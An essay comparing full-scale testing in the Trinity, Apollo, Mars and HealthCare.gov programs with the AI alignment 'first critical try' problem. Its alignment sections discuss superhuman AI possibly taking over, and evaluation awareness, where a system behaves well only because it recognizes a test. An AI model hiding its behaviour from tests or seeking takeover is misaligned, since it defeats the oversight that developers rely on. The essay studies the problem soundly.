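# Full-Scale Testing Before the Critical Attempt: Engineering Programs and AI Alignment

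## Full-scale tests, critical attempts and the alignment problem

A full-scale test is a trial of a complete system, running at full capability, before the attempt that counts. Two of the best-known engineering programs of the twentieth century had one. The Manhattan Project exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert less than a month before the United States dropped the same type of bomb on Nagasaki (Grant, 2020, *The Trinity test*). NASA flew Apollo's Saturn V rocket without a crew before it put one aboard. Both were integration programs, meaning their success depended on many separately developed parts working together.

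AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers intend, including when the system could act otherwise. Some people in the field worry that they will have no full-scale test for the systems that matter most, because an AI able to overpower its makers is dangerous to test at full capability. How much that matters depends on what a full-scale test does for an engineering program and whether anything else can serve the same purpose.

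### Testing the parts and testing the whole

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, opened on 1 October 2013 and ran into trouble. The contractor CGI Federal had built the federal site, which served 36 states, and another contractor, QSSI, had designed the part that helped verify applicants' income and other personal details. Later that month, executives of both firms testified to Congress that each contractor had tested its own components, but that nobody had tested the system from end to end until the last couple of weeks before launch, according to Associated Press' *HealthCare.gov failures surface at Hill hearing* (2013). They also said that end-to-end testing was the government's job, though contractors under questioning could be expected to say so. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also found that the site and its supporting systems had gone live without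 full testing.

Each contractor working alone ran component tests, which are trials of one part or subsystem on its own. The late end-to-end run was an attempt at a full-scale test. Opening day was the critical attempt, the first use in which failure causes the harm the program most needs to avoid, and that harm may be irreparable. Alignment writers call this the "first critical try". HealthCare.gov was a mild case because engineers can fix a website while people are using it, and GAO reports that the performance problems shrank significantly once the government acted.

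A spacecraft arriving at Mars gets no such second chance. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and two small probes called Deep Space 2 within a few months in 1999. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) described space missions as a "one strike and you are out" activity, in which a single mistake can end the mission even if thousands of functions go right.

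### Why sound parts can fail together

The computer scientist John Rushby grants in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) that engineers predict a system's behavior from its components quite successfully "most of the time". That is good enough when the worst outcome is a laptop that occasionally locks up, but not for properties that must hold all the time, such as the laptop not catching fire. When such a property fails, investigators generally find that the components interacted in a way nobody expected. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines, not smaller components.

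Many of these interactions happen at interfaces, the places where one part hands something to another. Mars Climate Orbiter missed its orbit because the contractor, Lockheed Martin, supplied data in English units to navigators who expected metric. A good component test could have caught that error, since the specification called for metric, so Artemis I, the first flight of NASA's current moon program, is a clearer example. The teams for the rocket, the capsule and the ground systems each had a high-fidelity laboratory, and they lent one another portable emulators (stand-ins that imitate a missing part). Even so, many problems appeared only when the actual flight and ground systems came together at Kennedy Space Center, according to *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, a paper by Gill, Gurecki and other NASA engineers on how closely ground tests should copy flight.

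Shared loads can also cause failures. Before the International Space Station's US laboratory module flew, engineers ran it on the ground through something like an ordinary working day. They ran file transfers, the robotic workstation and several crew laptops, with the whole vehicle under power and the flight computer loaded to its maximum. The primary computers crashed because their processors could not finish their tasks in the time allowed. Gill and colleagues trace the fault to the software development laboratory, where simulations had understated the traffic on the module's data lines. The programmers reworked the software and retested it before launch.

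Timing can also cause failures. Mars Polar Lander was to shut off its descent engines when sensors signaled that its legs had touched the ground. The legs unfolded earlier, during the descent, and the jolt could produce a false touchdown signal. Such signals are common in moving mechanisms, but nobody had required the software to clear them before it used the sensor readings to determine whether the lander was down. The engines therefore most likely shut off while the lander was still falling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the legs and the software both performed correctly. They argue from cases like this that safety is a property of the whole system, so an inspector who finds a valve reliable still can't tell from the valve whether the plant is safe.

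Component tests are still useful, and engineers can find some bad interactions without a full-scale test. Rushby's example is a safety device called a self-checking pair. Two identical processors receive the same input *x* and compute the same function *f*, and a checker shuts the pair down if their answers differ. The obvious weakness is that both processors could break in the same way. An automated search of an abstract model of the design found a less obvious one before anybody had built anything. The component that distributes the input might send a wrong value *y* to one processor and a different wrong value *z* to the other. If *f(y)* = *f(z)* but neither equals *f(x)*, the checker passes on a wrong result even though both processors are working correctly. A simple fix is to have the checker compare the inputs too, but this does not catch the case in which the distributor sends the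 same wrong value to both processors. In 2011, Rushby judged that engineers could not, in general, guarantee "all the time" properties by reasoning from components, though he thought it a good research problem.

### What a useful full-scale test requires

A program can run something that it calls a full-scale test and learn little from it. For the test to do its work, five things have to be in place:

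1. The whole system is present, at full capability.
2. Failure is affordable.
3. Conditions resemble those of the real attempt, and the thing under test does not behave differently because it is a test.
4. Engineers can find the cause of a failure.
5. There is time, and hardware, to repair the fault and try again.

The list organizes the material here. It does not come from an engineering standard, but each item has a counterpart in spaceflight practice.

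Programs often can't test the whole system together, or decide that doing so costs too much. NASA's systems engineering handbook provides for tests at every level from the single component upward, and calls for the final end-to-end test to use the actual flight hardware in its flight configuration "if possible". Boeing prepared its crew capsule's software for a first orbital test flight in 2019 by testing one part of the mission at a time. It never ran one continuous test of the roughly 48 hours from launch to docking, and the capsule failed to reach the space station.

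That capsule carried no crew, so the flight still served as a test, and Boeing and NASA could bear its failure. A bearable failure may be expensive, but the program survives it and the harm stays within what people accepted beforehand. The Space Shuttle program made failures easier to bear in another way, by firing the engines of a complete vehicle while it stayed on the ground. Engineers did this seven times, at least once for each new orbiter. Gill and colleagues credit such large integrated tests with exposing faults that lower-level tests would have missed. But holding the Shuttle down also made the test less like a launch, so two items on the list conflict here.

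A test's likeness is how closely its conditions match those of the critical attempt in the respects that affect the outcome. Engineers may not know beforehand which respects those are. The Shuttle's solid rocket motors passed seven test firings before the first flight in 1981, but the motor lay on its side in those tests, which did not cover the full range of temperatures in which the Shuttle might fly. Until January 1986, the coldest launch had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit. On the morning of Challenger's last flight, crews measured 25 degrees on one booster and 8 on the other. Gill and colleagues accept that NASA's culture shaped the decision to launch, but they consider the untested cold central to the accident.

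Unlike a booster, an AI system might be able to recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Alignment researchers call this ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". It is the reason for the second half of the third item, which most engineers never have to think about.

Engineers learn little from a failed test unless they can work out what went wrong. Under NASA's handbook, they therefore stop when they see a discrepancy and, if they can, analyze it while the test setup is still intact. Investigators of the Mars Polar Lander loss lacked that kind of evidence. The lander's designers had provided no telemetry (data radioed back during flight) for the descent, so the investigators had to reconstruct the loss from the design and from later ground tests. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had managed the missions, and its review board wrote in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep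 Space 2 Loss* that it had little doubt early engine shutdown was the probable cause, but could not rule out others. For the Deep Space 2 probes, the board had four plausible explanations and no way to choose among them. It could still recommend changes, and its main recommendation for NASA's next Mars lander was telemetry during the descent.

Finally, there is the chance to repair the system and repeat the test, which is easy to give up without noticing. Lockheed Martin ran a full-scale test of Mars Polar Lander's landing gear before launch. A design error had left the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly, so they produced no signals and the false touchdown signal did not appear. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Spaceflight Now reported that when engineers later tested a similar lander intended for 2001, the sensors tripped as the legs deployed in four out of five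 tests. A single repeat of the earlier test would therefore probably have exposed the fault. Deep Space 2's managers deleted the planned system-level impact test because of cost and schedule. HealthCare.gov's end-to-end testing came so late that there was little time to act on whatever it found.

### The alignment problem

The phrase "including when the system could act otherwise" is the demanding part of the definition of alignment. People can switch off a weak AI system with bad aims. The concern is superhuman systems, which are more capable than people at most of the tasks that matter for gaining or keeping control. Such a system, or a group of them, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disempower humanity if it tried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, places the critical attempt at the first moment when AI has this advantage.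 Until then, people are safe at least partly because a takeover would fail, but afterward their safety depends on the AI not choosing to attempt one.

Testing such a system at full capability would require putting it in a position to take over, so a failed test would be the disaster the test was meant to prevent. People could survive a failed test of a weaker or more confined system, but that would not test the same thing, and the system may behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested or that an attempt to take over would fail.

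People disagree about whether the situation is that stark. Carlsmith himself thinks it may be possible to keep any single AI from ever reaching such a position, and he notes that developers can still learn from failures short of catastrophe. He also observes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, generally by learning enough beforehand in similar settings with lower stakes. A core part of the concern, as he describes it, is that AI may not offer such settings.

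Trinity and Apollo may have succeeded partly because engineers could rehearse, so it is unclear what alignment, which cannot rehearse, can learn from them. Looking back on Apollo, NASA named the depth and breadth of its testing as the single most important factor in the spacecraft's reliability. If that is right, some of what people admire in these programs may depend on rehearsal, and copying their organization or urgency would miss what made them work. But engineers did a good deal of the testing on components, and they also relied on analysis and on instruments that let them see what had gone wrong. None of these methods obviously requires a full-scale test.

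## The Trinity test: making failure affordable

The Manhattan Project built two kinds of atomic bomb but tested only one at full scale. Little Boy, which destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, fired one piece of uranium into another. Fat Man, which struck Nagasaki three days later, used conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. Trinity tested this second method, called implosion. The same laboratory, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, developed both bombs under the same wartime pressure, so comparing them shows what its scientists thought a full-scale test was for.

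### Why the implosion bomb needed a test

Los Alamos originally planned to use the gun method for plutonium too. In the spring of 1944, experiments by the physicist Emilio Segrè suggested that plutonium would start its chain reaction before the gun had brought the pieces together. By July the result was firm, and the laboratory dropped the plutonium gun without needing a nuclear test. That left implosion, which was much harder. The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2021) writes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that there was never a time when most of the scientists were confident enough to send an implosion bomb into combat without a full-scale test.

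Kenneth Bainbridge, the Harvard physicist who directed the test, gave two reasons for it. Going from laboratory experiments and theory to a working device was an "enormous step," and nobody wanted the first trial to be over enemy territory. If the bomb failed there, the United States would lose the advantage of surprise, and the Japanese might recover a large amount of plutonium. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the scientists were equally unwilling to hold the first trial in front of Japanese observers, which some people had suggested.

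The critical attempt was therefore the first use in combat, and Bainbridge worried that the bomb would be a dud. The attack that the program counted as a success killed nearly 40,000 people at Nagasaki by mid-November 1945, according to Carr's figures.

Trinity used up the country's entire supply of plutonium, which Atomic Archive counts as a third of the country's stockpile of atomic weapons. Testing the uranium bomb would have delayed the project more. A single Little Boy needed all the purified uranium-235 that the project had collected at the time, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023). In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the first gun-type uranium bomb around 1 August 1945 and the second only "before the end of the year". Plutonium was arriving faster,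 and after Nagasaki Groves expected another plutonium implosion bomb to be ready in little more than a week.

A plutonium test therefore delayed the program by weeks at most, while a uranium test could have delayed it by months. Groves's memorandum also allowed for a second implosion test if the first made it necessary, so the program had some room to repair a fault and try again.

### What stood in for a test of Little Boy

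Groves wrote in his memoir that there was never any idea of testing the gun-type bomb (reprinted on the blog Isegoria in *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb*, 2025). The usual explanation, given in the Department of Energy's *Gun-Type Design*, is that the design was simple and enriched uranium was scarce. *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (Carr, 2020) corrects the common claim that the bomb was "untested". Los Alamos never set off a full-scale nuclear explosion with the gun design, but it tested every component, and crews ran many trials of bombs that had most of their parts but no fissile material.

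Those trials left out the chain reaction, which physicists studied separately with an apparatus they called the Dragon machine. Otto Frisch, Philip Morrison and others built it in January 1945 and ran it in a canyon at Los Alamos, according to an interview held by the Nuclear Museum. The machine let a chain reaction grow for an instant at the runaway rate a bomb depends on, then shut it down before it could become an explosion. A laboratory summary, *Experiments with the Dragon Machine*, calls these the first "super-prompt-critical" experiments. In such an experiment, the reaction grows extremely fast because the neutrons released at the moment of fission are enough to drive it, without the small share that arrive later.

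Dick Malenfant, a retired Los Alamos physicist, told Carr that the Dragon experiments were the final verification that Little Boy would work. Carr goes further and calls the bomb's success a mathematical certainty, which is a strong claim to make in hindsight. The forecast at the time was less exact. On 24 July 1945, Groves's *Plan of Operations* (1945) put the expected force at more than 10,000 tons of TNT and possibly as much as 30,000. Carr gives the actual figure as 15,000. The scientists seem to have been nearly sure that the bomb would explode, but uncertain of its force by a factor of three.

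Theory was good enough for the gun bomb but not for implosion because the gun bomb had few steps, and the scientists could test most of them separately. Engineers could fire the gun with harmless material in place of the uranium, and physicists could watch a real chain reaction at low energy. They then had to calculate how the two would work together, using quantities they had measured in roughly the relevant conditions. In an implosion, the explosives, their timing and the behavior of metal under enormous pressure affected one another at once, and no laboratory experiment could reproduce the whole process with plutonium in place. Rushby's doubts about predicting a whole system from its parts apply much more strongly to implosion.

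Bainbridge's fear of handing fissile material to the enemy applied to Little Boy as well. A dud over Hiroshima would have been as bad as one over Nagasaki, and arguably worse, since no second uranium bomb was close to ready. The program took that risk because its scientists thought a dud was very unlikely.

### Preparing for the test to fail

According to *The Road to Trinity* (Whitacre, 2020), Bainbridge wanted flat, isolated land with reliable weather, near enough to Los Alamos for easy transport. He chose part of an Army bombing range about 200 miles south. Three shelters stood 10,000 yards (nearly six miles) from the tower that would hold the device. The Army kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready in case it had to evacuate residents. Officials also wrote two false press releases in advance. The first blamed the noise on an exploding ammunition dump, and the second added gas shells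 to explain any evacuation.

The scientists planned most elaborately for a partial failure, in which the conventional explosives would scatter the plutonium across the desert without starting a nuclear explosion. To keep the plutonium from scattering, the project ordered Jumbo, a steel vessel weighing more than 200 tons that could contain the conventional blast. Bainbridge remembered it as a physical sign of the time when the laboratory's hopes for implosion were lowest.

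The project abandoned the plan to use Jumbo in March 1945, when both confidence and plutonium production were rising. Groves wrote in his memoir that safety was another reason. Many of his scientists were predicting a nuclear explosion as small as 250 tons, and he thought that even at that size the container "would only create additional dangers". He suspected that the actual explosion might have thrown jagged pieces of its steel great distances. Jumbo would have limited the loss of plutonium if the bomb failed, but it stopped making sense once a success looked likely, because it would have made a successful test more dangerous.

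On 7 May, crews rehearsed by exploding a little over 100 tons of TNT on a 20-foot wooden platform at the same site. They practiced the timing, calibrated their instruments, and ran radioactive liquid through the explosives to see where an explosion would carry contaminated debris. A stray electrical signal set off the TNT a quarter of a second early, and they lost some of their data. In July, the same fault could have lost them measurements of an explosion that used up all their plutonium.

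A second trial, on 14 July, came much closer to the real device. The physicist Edward Creutz fired a full-size implosion assembly at Los Alamos, complete except for the plutonium. The first analysis of the data suggested that the implosion was too weak to set off a nuclear explosion. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, rechecked the data over the next few hours and concluded that Trinity would most likely work. Whitacre writes that the original calculation was wrong. The explosives chief, George Kistiakowsky, tried to calm the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, by betting him a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion would succeed.

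Bethe's reinterpretation of a discouraging result two days before a deadline ought to make people nervous. Groves had ordered the test for 16 July because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked, so everyone had a reason to want the data to look better. Bethe turned out to be right, but the program had to rely on his judgment only until the Trinity test in New Mexico. Without that test, the next check on his judgment would have been an attack on Japan.

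### What Trinity measured

A thunderstorm delayed the test by about an hour and a half, and the device exploded just before 5:30 a.m. on 16 July. The scientists had surrounded it with hundreds of experiments and more than 50 cameras, some running at thousands of frames per second to capture the fireball's growth. Instruments in neighboring towns recorded the air blast and earth shock, as Bainbridge (1976) describes in *Preparations for the July 16 Test*.

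These instruments would have been especially valuable if the test had failed. In an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said his one worry that morning was that a component he had helped design might reduce the explosion to a fizzle. After a fizzle in the desert, the scientists would have had a chance of finding out whether his component was the cause, but they would have had very little to go on after a dud over Japan.

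The explosion was much larger than many people had expected. Its yield, meaning the total energy released, is still a matter of some dispute. Enrico Fermi made the quickest estimate by dropping scraps of paper as the shock wave passed and measuring how far it moved them. The researchers behind *July 16th Nuclear Explosion* compared the blast pressures with those from the May rehearsal. Others analyzed the radioactive debris. Carr collects most of the results:

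| Estimate | Yield in tons of TNT |
| --- | --- |
| Low forecasts recalled by Groves | 250 |
| Blast gauges, compared with the May rehearsal | about 9,900 |
| Fermi's scraps of paper | 10,000 |
| First analysis of radioactive debris | about 18,000 |
| Official figure | 21,000 |
| Recent Los Alamos reassessment | 24,800 ± 2,000 |

The blast gauge readings don't really contradict the later figures, because a nuclear explosion releases much of its energy as heat and radiation, which pressure gauges don't measure. The uncertainty didn't matter to the decision in 1945, since even the lowest measurement showed that the implosion method worked.

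The United States dropped Fat Man on Nagasaki on 9 August, 24 days after Trinity. Carr gives its yield as 21,000 tons, the same as the official figure for the test. On the question that had divided the scientists, the test therefore matched the critical attempt very well. The match was weaker for delivery, because the Trinity device sat on a tower, while Fat Man had to survive a flight in a B-29 and a long fall. The test also provided no evidence about the risk of a crash on takeoff. A week before Trinity, the physicist Norman Ramsey sent Oppenheimer a memo titled *Dangers from Accidental Detonations* (1945). The crew that attacked Hiroshima armed Little Boy in midair because of concerns about such accidents.

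### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The remote site and the shelters could protect people only from an explosion of limited size. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had asked a small group of colleagues whether an atomic bomb might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. The bomb might heat the surrounding air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and the energy released would heat the neighboring air and cause more fusion.

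No test site is remote enough to contain that kind of failure, so the scientists had to rule it out by calculation before they could run the test. Bethe told Horgan that he looked at the problem in 1942 and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", and that Teller quickly agreed.

The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but the historian Alex Wellerstein has found only references to it. Wellerstein, who discusses the episode on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, thinks the reasoning before the test was probably similar to that in LA-602.

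LA-602 compares how fast hot air gains energy from nitrogen fusion with how fast it loses energy through radiation from its electrons. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Fusion can spread only if the gains exceed the losses at a temperature a bomb can reach. Konopinski and his colleagues had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch. The losses still exceeded the gains. The safety margin shrank at very high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far.

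The physicists left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for more work because their argument was complicated and had too little experiment behind it. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at Trinity than they would be for a future hydrogen bomb, because in July the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein points out that Teller was trying to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe.

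Bethe made a separate argument that depended less on the details, in an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted in 2020. He compared the air around an atomic bomb with the inside of a star, where conditions favor nuclear reactions much more. Even there, the relevant reactions are so slow that the sun would take several million years to use up its carbon. In effect, stars had already provided a more severe test. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory reexamined the problem and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) might, but only if a 20-million-megaton bomb started it.

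The odds often attached to this story come from an interview that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. Horgan reports that Compton approved the test after calculating a probability slightly below one in three million. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives a figure about nine times higher, three in one million, and describes it as the threshold above which Compton would have stopped the project, not as an estimate. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition.

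It seems best to ignore the number, since no surviving calculation produces it. The case for safety rested instead on energy losses exceeding gains under pessimistic assumptions, and on evidence from the stars. The remaining doubt was whether the scientists had left something out, which is hard to express as odds. The physicist Percy Bridgman raised this worry in 1946, when the military was planning an underwater nuclear test. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anybody had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory.

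James Conant, one of the officials who watched Trinity, recalled that a few minutes before the explosion people had joked about the bomb igniting the atmosphere. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that this had happened.

### Fallout on the neighbors

The scientists were right about the atmosphere but less successful with fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air. Groves recalled that nobody paid attention to it until the chemist Joseph Hirschfelder raised the subject about six months before the test. In a memo quoted by the National Security Archive, Hirschfelder and a colleague, John Magee, later warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation.

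Oppenheimer was more optimistic. Three weeks before the test, he wrote that even under the most extreme assumptions no community would receive a serious dose. The May rehearsal had seemed to support him. Louis Hempelmann, the project's radiation safety chief, estimated that 98 percent of the radioactive material had gone into the sky, and he saw very little chance that any of it would reach the ground. But Trinity was about 200 times as powerful as the rehearsal. Grant notes that its 100-foot tower, meant partly to limit fallout, was too short for an explosion of that size.

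Shortly before the test, the project's doctors set the evacuation threshold at 15 roentgens per hour (the roentgen was the usual unit of radiation exposure). Three hours after the explosion, Magee measured 20 in a canyon about 20 miles from the tower. Another monitor recorded 15 near the village of Bingham. They ordered no evacuation because they believed nobody lived in the worst places.

The Ratliff family lived on a ranch about a mile from the canyon. The project had tried to map every household in the area but had missed theirs, and its doctors didn't find the couple and their young grandson until the next day. It had rained overnight, so the family may have been drinking contaminated water. The doctors measured the radiation and decided not to move them for the moment. Hempelmann later estimated their exposure at 49.4 roentgens over six weeks. That was below the project's limit of 75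 roentgens over two weeks, but about ten times the current annual limit for US Department of Energy workers.

Decades after the test, Hempelmann himself said that "we were just damn lucky". The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2020 that it could not firmly estimate how many cancers the test may have caused.

The Manhattan Project could bear the consequences of the Trinity test, but it is not clear that the Ratliffs could, and they had not agreed to them beforehand. Newspapers told people in the region that ammunition had exploded. The fallout came from a successful test, which worked better than many of its designers had expected.

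### Castle Bravo

The same thing happened on a much larger scale on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced about 15 million. They had assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the yield, but it contributed a great deal.

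Fallout landed on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and American ships took two to three days to evacuate the islanders. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The fallout reached people partly because winds carried the cloud east toward the inhabited islands, and partly because planners had drawn the danger zone for a smaller explosion.

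Measured against the lowest forecasts, Trinity's yield was a much bigger surprise than Castle Bravo's. It was more than 80 times the 250-ton forecast that Groves recalled. The people in the shelters were safe anyway, which suggests that the planners hadn't relied on those forecasts when they decided how far away the shelters should be. A wide safety margin was also easier to provide for a bomb of 21,000 tons than for one of 15 million tons.

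Castle Bravo shows that a full-scale test can be a dangerous way to find out what a system will do. The test revealed the designers' mistake, but the danger zone was based on the same mistaken calculation. Konopinski and his colleagues had guarded against this kind of error by assuming the worst about reactions they couldn't measure. Bravo's designers could have done the same with their fuel only if they had recognized that they didn't know how it would behave.

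## Apollo and Artemis: flying the whole vehicle without a crew first

The people most at risk from a new moon rocket are its crew, so NASA could reduce the danger by first flying the complete vehicle without them, an option the Manhattan Project did not have. If the rocket exploded, NASA would lose a great deal of money and perhaps years of work, but no astronauts would die.

NASA flew the Saturn V twice without a crew before it put people on one, whereas the Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first trip to orbit. The second Saturn V flight went badly, so unlike Trinity, which worked, it is an example of what engineers do after a full-scale test goes wrong. NASA had about eight months to work out the causes before it launched a crew on the third Saturn V.

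### One stage at a time, or everything at once

The Saturn V had three stages, which fired one after another and dropped away when finished. The top of the rocket carried the command module, which held the crew, and the service module, which held the spacecraft's main engine and supplies. Later flights also carried a lander called the lunar module.

Rocket engineers usually tested a multistage rocket from the bottom up. Under the plan that Apollo inherited, the first Saturn V would fly with a working first stage and dummy stages above it. The second would add a working second stage, and so on until the whole vehicle flew. Wernher von Braun, whose team at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was designing the rocket, recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that his engineers had learned from hard experience to make only one major change between flights. They expected at least ten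 uncrewed flights before risking a crew, and a Moon landing on perhaps the seventeenth flight.

George Mueller took over NASA's human spaceflight office in September 1963 and concluded within two months that the existing test plan was too slow. President Kennedy had called for a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and Congress wanted to cut NASA's budget. Mueller came from Air Force missile programs, where engineers had begun to fly complete missiles from the start. On 31 October, he told NASA's field centers in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963) that the first Saturn V should have "all live stages" and carry a complete spacecraft. On the first two flights, the spacecraft would also re-enter the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the Moon. If both flights succeeded, a crew could conceivably ride the third rocket, although the official schedule showed the first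 crew on the seventh.

This approach is called all-up testing, and most of von Braun's senior staff disliked it. One of them remembered the reaction as "shock and incredulity". Others objected that nobody could estimate the probability that a first stage would work on its first flight, let alone three new stages together. Mueller replied "So what?" when Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V program, showed him side-by-side scale models of the rocket and the Minuteman missile and explained how much simpler the missile was.

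Von Braun had doubts too, but he came to think that Mueller's reasoning was "impeccable". The engineers would have used water as ballast in the dummy stages. Because water takes up much less room than liquid hydrogen, the test rocket would have been shorter than the real one, with different aerodynamics and bending, so the cautious test was less like the real flight than it seemed. They could have avoided this by filling full-size tanks with hydrogen, but then they might as well burn it. On 8 November, von Braun told Mueller that he saw no fundamental reason against an all-up first flight, and asked NASA to keep a fallback plan.

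Both sides had a point. Engineers who change one thing at a time have fewer possible causes to check when something fails. On an all-up flight, several new systems can fail together, and one failure can hide another. An early explosion also destroys the upper stages before they can fire, though this mainly wastes money, since dummy stages would not have taught the engineers much about the real ones either. If the flight goes well, they learn about every stage, and how the stages affect one another, from a single launch. Under the older method, they would have discovered the last of those interactions near the end of the program, with little time left to fix any problems.

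*Moonport*, a history of Apollo's launch facilities, calls this an "eggs-in-one-basket" decision and points out that NASA made it before any Apollo spacecraft had flown. Michael Collins, who later flew on Apollo 11, thought that recovering from a Saturn V explosion would have taken several years. A failed test without a crew would not have killed any astronauts, but the delay could easily have made NASA miss its deadline.

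### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, before any Saturn V had flown, a cabin fire killed the Apollo astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee on the ground at Cape Kennedy. They were in a command module on top of a smaller rocket, the Saturn IB, for a "plugs-out" test, a practice countdown with the spacecraft running on its own power.

NASA had classed the test as non-hazardous because the rocket held no fuel, so no emergency teams were standing by at the pad. But the cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained nylon netting, Velcro and other materials that burn fiercely in it. The hatch opened inward, and pressure from the fire held it shut. Investigators never established exactly what started the fire, although they suspected an electrical arc. As with the danger zone around Castle Bravo, planners had based their precautions on a different danger from the one that occurred.

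In one respect the test was more dangerous than the flight would have been. In space, the cabin would have held oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure. Engineers wanted the pressure inside to exceed the pressure outside, as it does in space, and on the ground this required filling the cabin with oxygen to slightly above sea-level pressure. Reproducing this one condition of flight gave a fire about three times as much oxygen. NASA had used pure oxygen on the pad throughout its two earlier crewed programs, Mercury and Gemini, without losing anyone to a cabin fire, which probably made the practice look safer than it was.

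NASA gave the command module a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, and switched to a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen on the pad. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968, but the uncrewed flights could go ahead in the meantime, which was another advantage of planning them.

### Apollo 4 and Apollo 5

Assembling the first Saturn V exposed many faults before launch. In March 1967 the teams were working through about 1,200 problems. In June they had to take the assembled rocket apart, because inspectors in California had found about 80 flawed welds in another second stage and the one already in the stack had similar flaws. NASA's *Apollo 4, the First Flight of the Saturn V* describes a practice countdown that was planned for six days and took more than two weeks. First-stage valves opened all at once instead of in sequence, moisture shorted cables in the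 third stage, and technicians had to replace the fuel cells that supplied the spacecraft's electricity. Rudolph said he was not surprised, since so many components were working together for the first time.

Apollo 4 lifted off on 9 November 1967. All three rocket stages were live, as were the command and service modules, and an instrumented stand-in for the lander measured loads during the climb. Engineers had planned 4,098 measurements in flight, about two-thirds of them on the rocket. They needed this much data partly because most of the hardware would not be recovered.

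The third stage reached orbit, shut down, coasted for about three hours and fired again, as it would have to when sending a crew to the Moon. The spacecraft climbed to more than 11,000 miles and then used its own engine to speed up on the way down. It entered the atmosphere at 24,974 miles per hour, close to the speed of a return from the Moon. The heat shield reached 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit while the cabin stayed comfortable. Von Braun told Rudolph afterward that he had never thought such a flawless first flight possible.

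NASA's *Manning Third Saturn V Test Accelerates Moon Landing* notes that Apollo 4 had mild "pogo", a lengthwise shaking that engineers knew from earlier rockets. The shaking did no harm on this flight.

Apollo 5 launched on a Saturn IB on 22 January 1968 to test the lunar module in Earth orbit. The module's computer shut down the descent engine after about four seconds because thrust was building more slowly than the software allowed. Controllers switched to a backup plan and fired both of the module's engines. According to NASA, this gave managers enough confidence to cancel a second uncrewed flight of the module.

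### Tracing a failure on Apollo 6

The second Saturn V, Apollo 6, lifted off on 4 April 1968 and flew well for about two minutes. Then the whole rocket shook lengthwise about five times a second, much harder than on Apollo 4. The shaking stopped within ten seconds. Four and a half minutes into the second stage's burn, one of its five engines lost thrust and shut down, and another shut down about a second later. The guidance system kept the remaining engines firing for longer, and the vehicle reached an elongated orbit. Two orbits later, the third stage failed to restart when controllers commanded it to. The ascent had also damaged panels around the lander's compartment.

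Von Braun argued that a crew would have come home safely, but added, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon." The flight had gone more or less as the opponents of all-up testing had feared. Several things had gone wrong in different parts of the rocket, and the evidence was at the bottom of the ocean or burning up in the atmosphere.

Engineers traced the engine failures to a common cause using data radioed back during the flight. Temperature sensors in the tail of the second stage detected a flow of cold gas starting 70 seconds into its burn, probably from liquid hydrogen fuel leaking near the top of engine number two. The flow grew about 40 seconds later, as the engine's thrust began to fall. Just before the engine shut down, the sensors detected hot gas in the same place. Engineers concluded that a small fuel line feeding the engine's igniter had cracked, leaked and then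 snapped, letting hot gas escape from the combustion chamber. The data from the third stage showed the same pattern.

Engine three was working normally when its neighbor lost pressure. The control system sent commands to close the neighbor's fuel and oxygen valves, but somebody had wired the stage incorrectly, so the oxygen command went to engine three and shut it down. A wiring mistake like this can stay hidden as long as every engine works, and it took a real engine failure to expose it.

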